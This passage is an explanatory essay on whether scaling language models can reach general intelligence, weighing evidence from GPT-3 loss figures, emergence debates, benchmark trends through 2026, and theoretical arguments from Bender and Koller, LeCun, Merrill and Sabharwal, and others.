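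GPT-3, the model that changed his mind, had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters (175 billion), and the computing to train it cost roughly $5 million. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of web text. Yet when given a few examples in the prompt, it could add numbers, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies from an American college entrance exam. Researchers call a prompt "few-shot" if it contains several worked examples (usually 10 to 100 in OpenAI's tests), "one-shot" if it contains one, and "zero-shot" if it contains none. Adding examples generally improved performance, especially in larger models.

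This was good evidence for the thesis, partly because OpenAI had changed little except the size of the model and the amount of training.

Gwern describes GPT-3 as having halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. He gets 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of 10, because GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The 1.73 comes from OpenAI's formula relating loss to compute, and OpenAI's scaling work measures loss in nats, as Kaplan and colleagues state in their notation. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.30, so the loss fell by about 25%. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for model size also gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so there isn't much doubt about the unit.

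The unit error makes Gwern's case look weaker than it was. He estimated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, and presented this as a smaller improvement than the previous one. With the units corrected, it would be slightly larger than the previous one, at 28%. However, the formula sets no lower limit on the loss, so it probably overestimates the improvement.

Differences in units also complicate the comparison with people. The text that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 4.2 bytes per token. At that rate, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, which is below the human figure of 0.7. Gwern guessed, from data he admits is thin, that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person and would need 2.2 million times the compute to catch up. That guess is hard to reconcile with the converted figure, though the conversion is rough because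 the GPT-3 and human figures come from different texts.

GPT-3 did not have human-level ability, so it is a mistake to treat a loss of 0.7 as the threshold for it. Gwern's error is to move from a model whose average loss is below 0.7 to one that predicts every passage as well as a person would, which is a far more demanding condition. A model can beat people on average by knowing more names and quotations, and still do worse on the rare passages that require thought. The thesis itself implies that those passages barely affect the average. Nobody knows what average loss would correspond to general intelligence, or whether any single number would.

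### Flat curves and the question of speed

The blogger nostalgebraist was much less impressed. Soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared in 2020, he pointed out that few-shot scores on many individual tasks had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, at levels below those of smaller models trained specifically for those tasks. His examples included most of the reading comprehension tests and Word in Context, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Scores on other tasks were too noisy to show a trend. The curves for translation and some tests of common sense looked better. Loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew, so lower loss was evidently not improving performance on every task.

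A year later, nost (2021) gave a reason to distrust all few-shot curves, including the flat ones, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can work out which task the writer has in mind. GPT-3 was trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question may be a wrong answer. For example, a model can't learn French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so the pairs in a prompt must instead help by showing that the task is translation. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all.

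So a flat curve may reflect a bad prompt, as nost thinks OpenAI's prompt for Word in Context was. A rising curve may partly show that larger models are better at inferring the intended task from a prompt. He preferred to train a model briefly on each task before testing it, so that it didn't have to infer the task. On most of the tasks, BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well after such training as GPT-3 did from prompts. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its results from prompts showed, or most of its extra size added very little ability.

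nost had a similar complaint about subjective impressions. He quotes Gwern, who reports having to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find a good one, but only about five from GPT-3. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show why the other four poems failed. A student who scores 50% on a mathematics test might know half the material, or might know all of it but lose track at random. nost thought language models mostly failed in the second way, and that scale made such failures rarer without changing their nature.

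His more lasting objection concerns how fast abilities improve with scale. nost accepts that loss will keep falling, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. But this doesn't establish how much more compute it takes to make a model noticeably more capable. Scaling is a practical plan if it takes ten times as much, but if it takes 10^100 times as much, the thesis is true and makes no practical difference. The abilities that matter might even depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to detect it.

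This seems right. How much ability the next affordable increase in scale brings matters much more than whether lower loss brings ability in the limit. In 2021 the main evidence about that was the single step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is why people argued so intensely about a few noisy charts.

nost also made predictions, in a draft he published with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work and go on for longer before saying something absurd. GPT-3 had written a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and he expected GPT-4 to do this less often but still to do it. Larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other skills, and little would come of it.

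### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If ability rises steadily as loss falls, developers can use the gains from the last few increases in scale to judge the value of the next. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that ability often doesn't rise steadily. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbed steeply. On one of these, Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and most had read the flat curve as a ceiling, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

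nost himself doubted that such jumps were real. He thought models moved gradually from seeming to understand 10% of the time to seeming to understand 11% of the time, and that an apparent switch was almost always a product of how people measured. He allowed one exception, arithmetic. He later added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, included two that rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

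In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of the sudden jumps in measured ability as models scale, and they tested this explanation. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. At p = 0.5 this is 0.1%, which looks like complete inability. It rises to 11% at p = 0.8, 60% at p = 0.95 and 90% at p = 0.99.

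The same arithmetic connects ability to loss. The loss on one step is minus the logarithm of p, so the chance of getting all ten steps right is e raised to the power of minus ten times that loss. As p goes from 0.8 to 0.95, the loss per step falls from 0.22 to 0.05 nats. A chart would show loss declining steadily while correct answers surged. Longer tasks make the surge steeper. In a comment on nost's post, janus had already worked out the case of 100 tokens. Accuracy of 90% per token almost never produces a complete success, while 99% does so about 37% of the time and 99.9% about 90% of the time.

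Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit only for a fully correct answer, ability seemed to jump as the models grew. When they counted how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the right choice first. By choosing a harsh score, they also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

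So nost was largely right that models improve gradually. This makes it more plausible that ability rises steadily as loss falls, and it lets developers see progress before it shows in the headline score. But a jump can still matter even if it is an artefact of scoring. Someone who needs a working program has little use for one with nine correct functions and one fatal error, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for them. To predict when a model will become useful, a developer who knows that p is rising smoothly still has to know how many steps the useful tasks contain and how high p will go.

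### The record since GPT-4

The evidence now extends far beyond the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra put the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. These scores show that progress on the benchmarks has not slowed, but the points have no natural unit, so they can't be used to measure how far away general intelligence is.

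METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

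The arithmetic of p^10 helps in interpreting these figures. If a model were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would mean an 18% chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work, and a horizon of 214 minutes would mean about 0.3%. The growth in horizons could therefore come entirely from models making the same mistakes less often, which is close to what nost expected.

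In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. If METR's chart flattens from here on, the shortage of long tasks will probably explain it better than a lack of progress in the models.

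FrontierMath Tier 4 is also now too easy to measure much further progress. It is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist days. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier models' scores, but they can't account for most of the rise.

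This result is very hard to reconcile with nost's prediction that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning. He had described them as producing text that sounds like the product of reasoning, but an answer that only sounds right gets no credit on a problem with one correct answer. His expectations that models would improve gradually and go longer between failures have held up much better, and models have indeed taken over a good deal of routine writing, summarizing and translation. Most people now use these systems by prompting them, contrary to his view in 2020 that people would always prefer to train a model for each task over prompting a general one.

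### What produced the gains

Results since GPT-3 do not settle whether the pretraining thesis is right, because they isolate the effect of scale much less well than GPT-3 did. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI mainly changed the scale. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, developers enlarged pretraining, added a great deal of reinforcement learning, let models reason for much longer before answering, improved their data and found better algorithms. The published scores measure the combined effect of these changes. They directly support the claim that scaling works if present methods also keep improving, but give weaker support to the claim that scale alone is enough, since nobody outside the companies can tell how well GPT-4 would have done if it had only been made a thousand times larger.

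The timing suggests that the other ingredients mattered a lot. Epoch finds that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The dates match only loosely, because the estimated turning point comes five months before the release, and a break in a trend line is always somewhat uncertain.

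o1-preview persuaded some doubters. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) follows up an earlier post that had stressed the surprising gaps in language models' reasoning. It takes research on the new model as strong evidence that they can reason in general, and "hence" that they could scale straight to AGI. The first conclusion has aged well. The "hence" is too quick, because o1-preview differed from its predecessors in how OpenAI had trained it and in how long it thought. Its success shows that developers could get general reasoning out of a language model by adding something to pretraining.

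Andriy Burkov, who writes textbooks on machine learning, draws nearly the opposite lesson from two 2025 releases, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4. Both were large, neither had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, and both disappointed users. He concludes that without such training, making a model larger no longer brings any benefit. Two products are too little evidence for that conclusion. A model can disappoint users because of its price or mistakes in its training and still be better than a smaller one built the same way. The scaling laws also predict only a modest improvement in loss from a larger model, so users could be disappointed even if the larger size did help.

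Burkov's other point, that reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's output, is more useful. Because of this, it has been used mostly for mathematics, logic and code, and more recently for factual questions that a model can answer by searching. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems with definite answers, and METR's tasks are largely software work, so the most dramatic results come from the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. Progress there may not carry over to work that is harder to score, such as advising a client or running a school, and a definition of general intelligence that covers most cognitive tasks includes much of this work.

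Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so the model has to succeed sometimes. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time produces about one correct answer in a thousand attempts, which leaves very little to reward. At 80% per step, it produces more than a hundred. A modest improvement from pretraining can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works at all, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of GPT-6 Astra's ability came from each.

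Researchers could still learn a lot by training models of several sizes on the same data, giving them the same reinforcement learning and reasoning time, and comparing the results. Marin does the pretraining half of this publicly with its Delphi models, which have up to 25 billion parameters. Developers presumably run such comparisons privately to decide how to spend their budgets, but they have little reason to publish them.

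## Whether learning from text has limits that scale cannot remove

The third premise of the argument for scale is that this training can teach everything general intelligence needs. Many critics of this premise argue from principle rather than from the results of particular models. Some think text leaves out something every learner needs. Others think that writing one token at a time makes long answers unreliable, or that there are mathematical limits on which problems a network can solve. If any of them is right, a model's loss could keep falling without the model ever reaching general intelligence.

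Several of these arguments also apply to people. Most definitions of general intelligence take people as the standard, so a limit that people share can't keep a machine from reaching it.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define the meaning of an expression as its relation to a communicative intent, the purpose someone has in using it, and understanding as recovering that intent. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened, so the intent concerns something outside language. A model that only learns to predict text is given the expressions but never the intents. Bender and Koller argue that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it, so no amount of text could teach such a model what words mean.

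They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only say "Cool idea, great job!", a reply it has seen follow similar messages. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot give her a useful answer.

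The story assumes that the octopus predicts by matching new messages to similar-looking old ones. This contradicts Gwern's pretraining thesis, under which the octopus would have to work out something about ropes, coconuts and bears to predict well enough, because the replies depend on them.

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, stresses that Bender and Koller meant the story as an illustration, not a test for real systems. But they also predicted that a text-only system would fail any sufficiently sensitive test. The essay recounts that, in an appendix, they gave GPT-2 simple arithmetic problems, which it got wrong, and judged such problems to be beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, was adding numbers that same year. The bear example is harder to judge because it was supposed to show how a person copes with something new, and advice about bears is common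 on the web. GPT-3 gave Gwern reasonable advice after some coaxing.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument alone supports no predictions about tasks carried out entirely in language, and no firm ones about models that also learn from images. Bender and Koller largely accept the point about other kinds of data. They concede that a model could partly learn what Java programs mean from the unit tests in public code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, if its developers equipped it to recognize those tests. Developers now train models on images and reward them for code that passes tests, so the premise that a model learns only from expressions no longer describes the leading systems, though it still describes the largest part of their training.

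In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" means something but doesn't pick out any object, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. They would also recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one bought and tracked entirely online, so no list of objects fixes what "postage stamp" means. According to conceptual role theory, the view they defend, a word gets most of its meaning from its connections with other concepts, which for "postage stamp" include payment, letters and delivery. Text carries traces of those connections because its writers were using them. On this view, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, much as people who had never heard of H2O lacked part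 of the concept of water.

Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of color space, meaning which colors are close to which. A few examples are then enough to match this geometry to actual colors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews similar work with images, in which researchers map word representations from language models onto those of vision models and retrieve the right visual concepts. Bender and Koller could correctly reply that the color examples supply the missing side of the relation, but if a few are enough, the text had already supplied most of the structure. The argument about scale depends more on how much a model still has to learn from outside text than on whether its knowledge counts as meaning.

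### What a network can build from sequences

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can represent something it was never shown. They trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them. The model received each game as a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, without being given the rules or told there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it chose an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

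Memorization doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they used the same method on an untrained model.

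A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes later work that found the model stores the board in a simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought. It represents each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white.

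This result is a serious problem for the claim that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it. The model was given only form, the lists of moves, and it recovered the board the moves are about. Othello is an easy case, though, because it has strict rules and the list of moves is a complete record of the game, while text about the world is incomplete and sometimes false.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, where they trained a model to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen, but such predictions don't require the law of gravity, since Kepler could make them by describing orbits as ellipses. To test whether the model had also learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it briefly on a small set of examples of the force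 on each planet. The forces it then predicted fitted a nonsensical law, which was different for each slice of the data. Their Othello models extrapolated more according to which moves were legal next than according to the board itself. So a model can contain a representation of the world and still not rely on it in a new task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with planets to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model had to learn from training which intervals were close together, and it never learned a good map of space. Without reliable distances, it could not have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stabilize the model's predictions. The model then fitted ellipses,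 as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it began to represent Newtonian forces.

In related tests, widening the network barely improved the map of space, while reducing the number of intervals helped a great deal. This counts against the claim that scale alone is enough and fits the view that scale works with better methods. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. The idea that a planet's next position depends only on its last few positions is already part of physics, and researchers can't give a model that kind of help with a law that is still unknown.

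### What a sentence leaves out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turned the octopus argument into a theorem. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that a coworker should bring one. The word alone doesn't settle this. Cheng and Cotterell divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning, given only the words, into a part that remains even in context and a part that context would remove:

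H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, and H measures uncertainty. If there are k possible meanings, a reader who sees only the utterance recovers the right one with a probability p that satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. Suppose there are five possible meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. Then no reader can be right more than about 83% of the time. The bound holds for any system, with any amount of training text.

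The theorem also holds for a person who reads the same words without the context. Cheng and Cotterell count everything except the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation, which a language model usually has in its prompt. The theorem is therefore a good reason to give models more context, including images of the scene, but it doesn't show that a model trained on text would fail to use that context. Majumdar's floor on loss is similar in this respect.

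### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's best-known argument rests on language models being autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the answer never recovers, then an answer of n steps is right with probability (1 − e)^n, as in the ten-step example of all-or-nothing scoring. With an error rate of 1% per step, 37% of hundred-step answers are correct, but only 0.004% of thousand-step ones.

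In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun writes that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that the remedy is to stop making models autoregressive. He was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) acknowledges that the argument's algebra is correct, but the algebra describes real systems only if their errors are independent and cannot be corrected. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption that errors cannot be corrected is even less plausible. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out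 that a model reasoning in writing can detect and correct a wrong answer it has reached, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

Even a modest ability to recover from errors changes the result greatly. Suppose a model goes off course on 1% of steps, but then has a 10% chance of recovering at each later step. Its chance of being on course levels off at about 91%, however long the answer gets. An outside check also helps. If 37% of attempts succeed and a program can recognize a correct one, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time.

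Errors are harder to correct in some kinds of work. In Majumdar's analysis, the accumulated error stays below a fixed bound when each token depends mainly on those near it, as in structured output such as code. When distant parts depend on each other, as in free-form writing, the model can't avoid a minimum error, although periodic checks can reduce the damage. Similarly, in Majumdar's survey of benchmarks, the best scores have stopped rising close to the maximum on some mathematics tests but well below it on most writing tests. Disagreement among human readers about what makes writing good would also produce that pattern.

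A mathematician also writes a proof one step at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. Long proofs are possible because mathematicians reread their work and have others check it. The time horizons METR measures for models have grown from minutes to hours, even though the models still write token by token. LeCun's argument therefore describes unchecked work well, but it is a poor reason to think that long tasks are out of reach.

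### What a child sees

LeCun's other argument is that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes. A large language model trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each, has taken in about 60 terabytes. The child has therefore received nearly twice as much data, almost none of it text.

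The comparison is closer than it sounds, because at 4.2 bytes per token, the ratio in Kaplan and colleagues' text, the 20 trillion tokens would come to 84 terabytes. More importantly, bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, and this kind of repetition is why video files compress so well. Text is repetitive too, but people wrote it to record things worth telling, including much that no child could observe, such as events in the Roman Senate.

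People born blind are intelligent although they receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data that LeCun counts, so general intelligence doesn't require vision. Text alone may still not be enough, because blind children also learn from sound, touch, movement and the results of their own actions. LeCun's argument is more convincing as a claim about that kind of experience than as a count of bytes. Even then, it is a reason to train on video and robot data, which the strong scaling hypothesis has always allowed.

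His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In a JEPA, one network converts the observed part of a scene into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and another does the same for what comes next or for a hidden part of the scene. A third network, the predictor, estimates the second summary from the first. Training reduces the error in that estimate, so the summaries can leave out whatever is unpredictable.

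The system could predict correctly without learning anything useful by giving everything the same summary. Designers prevent this in various ways, such as making one of the summarizing networks a slowly updated copy of the other. To plan, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action whose result is closest to its goal.

Meta produced the best-known demonstration before LeCun left to found AMI Labs. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot footage. It could then direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen, which is a real achievement with so little robot data. But to support LeCun's case against language models, AMI Labs would need to show much more, such as an ability that JEPA systems learn and language models trained on the same video and robot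 data do not.

It isn't clear that JEPA avoids compounding errors either. To plan several steps ahead, it has to feed its predictions back in as input. Liu and colleagues note that errors build up especially fast when a model predicts continuous quantities, since nothing corrects a slightly wrong value. A fixed vocabulary of tokens corrects some small errors, because each output is rounded to one of those tokens. Liu and colleagues worked around the problem by training on noisy inputs. JEPA's designers could do the same, but designers of language models can use similar remedies.

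### What one pass can compute

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, it processes the whole prompt in parallel through those layers, with no extra time for a hard question. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that if the numbers inside the network have limited precision, any problem it solves in one pass can also be solved by a circuit whose number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The problems such circuits can solve make up a class called TC⁰.

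Suppose someone lists a long series of shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ended up. The natural method is to follow the cups one shuffle at a time. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that no circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can find the answer for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in one pass either. A larger transformer with more layers could handle longer lists, but some lists would always be too long for it.

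More parameters don't remove this limit, but written reasoning does. A model that writes down the position of the cups after every shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups, along with any other process that has a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a practical computation.

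These results concern what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, which training may not find. Still, they explain why letting models reason at length helped so much, and why testing only a model's immediate answer can badly underestimate its ability. Similarly, most people could work out the result of a hundred shuffles with a pencil, but few could give it immediately after hearing the shuffles read out.

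### Impossibility proofs

Cheng and Cotterell recall that E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences, and is never told that a sentence is ungrammatical, can't in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. The theorem still holds, but researchers made progress by estimating how probable each sentence is instead of trying to identify the grammar exactly, and this turned out to be enough for most purposes.

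In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the much broader claim that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, however much computing power companies buy. To support this, they imagine a developer who can sample examples of what people do in different situations and wants a program whose behavior is human-like at least somewhat more often than chance. They prove that, given a standard assumption about computational complexity, no practical method can be guaranteed to find such a program.

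Michael Guerzhoy replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that some possible patterns of behavior are hard to learn, including patterns that a mathematician could design to be as hard as possible. Human behavior is one particular, highly structured pattern. A proof that covered it would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for which patterns neural networks learn easily. This objection seems decisive, because a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter.

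The theorem implies that nobody can count on finding a human-like mind from examples of behavior, though such minds can exist. Evolution produced them without imitating examples, so their existence doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that a blind search can succeed without any guarantee that it will.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several proofs that language models must sometimes hallucinate, which here means giving a wrong answer.

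| What they prove | How the proof works | Does it cover people? |
|---|---|---|
| For any list of models that a computer could generate, some set of correct answers defeats them all | It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't say, and so on down the list | Yes, if a computer could simulate a brain |
| Every model is wrong about infinitely many computer programs when asked whether they will ever stop | Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this for all programs | Yes, on the same condition |
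| A model of finite size gets some answers wrong | There are more possible sets of answers than short programs to produce them | Yes, since brains are finite |
| Learning arbitrary facts takes at least as many examples as there are facts, and usually more | Facts without any pattern give no clue to one another | Yes |

The proof about lists of models is the least worrying. Its "correct answers" are correct only because the proof defines them to differ from the models' answers, whereas the capital of France doesn't depend on any model's output. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails infinitely often, but their proof contains a slip. To choose which model fails on question k, it takes the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one failure per model. Choosing the models in an order that returns to each one infinitely often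 would fix this.

Programmers do ask whether programs stop, but usually about programs written to be understandable, and they can accept "I don't know" as an answer, while the proof allows only yes or no. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's date of birth, but both people and models can look it up. All of these proofs would be consistent with a system that was wrong once in a billion questions. As Majumdar comments, such proofs show that failure must occur, but not how much to expect.

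### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that become harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

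Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles but did worse on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke, and he later acknowledged that it contained mistakes. It correctly points out that the Apple team marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space on Tower of Hanoi. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves (2^15 − 1), so at about ten tokens a move the answer would need over 300,000 tokens, and the limit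 was 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models did well.

The limit on length can't explain every failure, because the ten-disc puzzle takes only 1,023 moves, which would fit easily. Compounding errors explain more. In that puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got about 100 moves right before its first mistake, which suggests an error rate of around 1% a move. At that rate, a model would solve 73% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of seven-disc puzzles and 0.003% of ten-disc puzzles. A steady error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse, just as all-or-nothing scoring made abilities seem to emerge suddenly. LeCun's formula fits this case well because the models had to write out every move and nothing checked them. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

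The failure on River Crossing is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen far fewer River Crossing puzzles of that size in training.

### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that the central weakness of neural networks is that they do well on cases like those in their training data and badly on cases outside it, even when a simple rule covers both. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still puts a 0 at the end, because it has learned that the last digit is always 0. A person would conclude from the same examples that the task is to copy the number.

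If Marcus is right, adding data makes failures rarer because fewer cases are unfamiliar, but it doesn't teach models to apply a rule wherever it holds. The model of planetary orbits whose predictions fit a different law of gravity in each slice of data is good evidence for him. Othello-GPT is evidence against him, since it made legal moves in games from a part of the game tree left out of its training, though some positions in those games can also arise from other openings.

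The results of 2026 have weakened his case most in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is hard to explain by familiarity with the problems, because mathematicians wrote them for the test. A model that could only repeat solutions it had seen would have solved almost none of them. It may still have seen the methods it needed, but human mathematicians also work mostly by combining known methods in new ways.

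Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) say in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding. Those subjects have precise concepts and rules that people worked out long ago, and Belova and colleagues think models generalize poorly where nobody has written such rules down. They propose building the missing structure by hand, such as maps of how medical concepts relate, and training small specialist models on examples generated from it.

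Their diagnosis is plausible, but Burkov's point about reinforcement learning suggests another explanation, because answers in these subjects are also the easiest to score. If what is missing in other subjects is structure, models will stay weak in them until someone writes the rules down. But if it is a reliable way to score attempts, better scoring could bring the same gains without a different kind of model.

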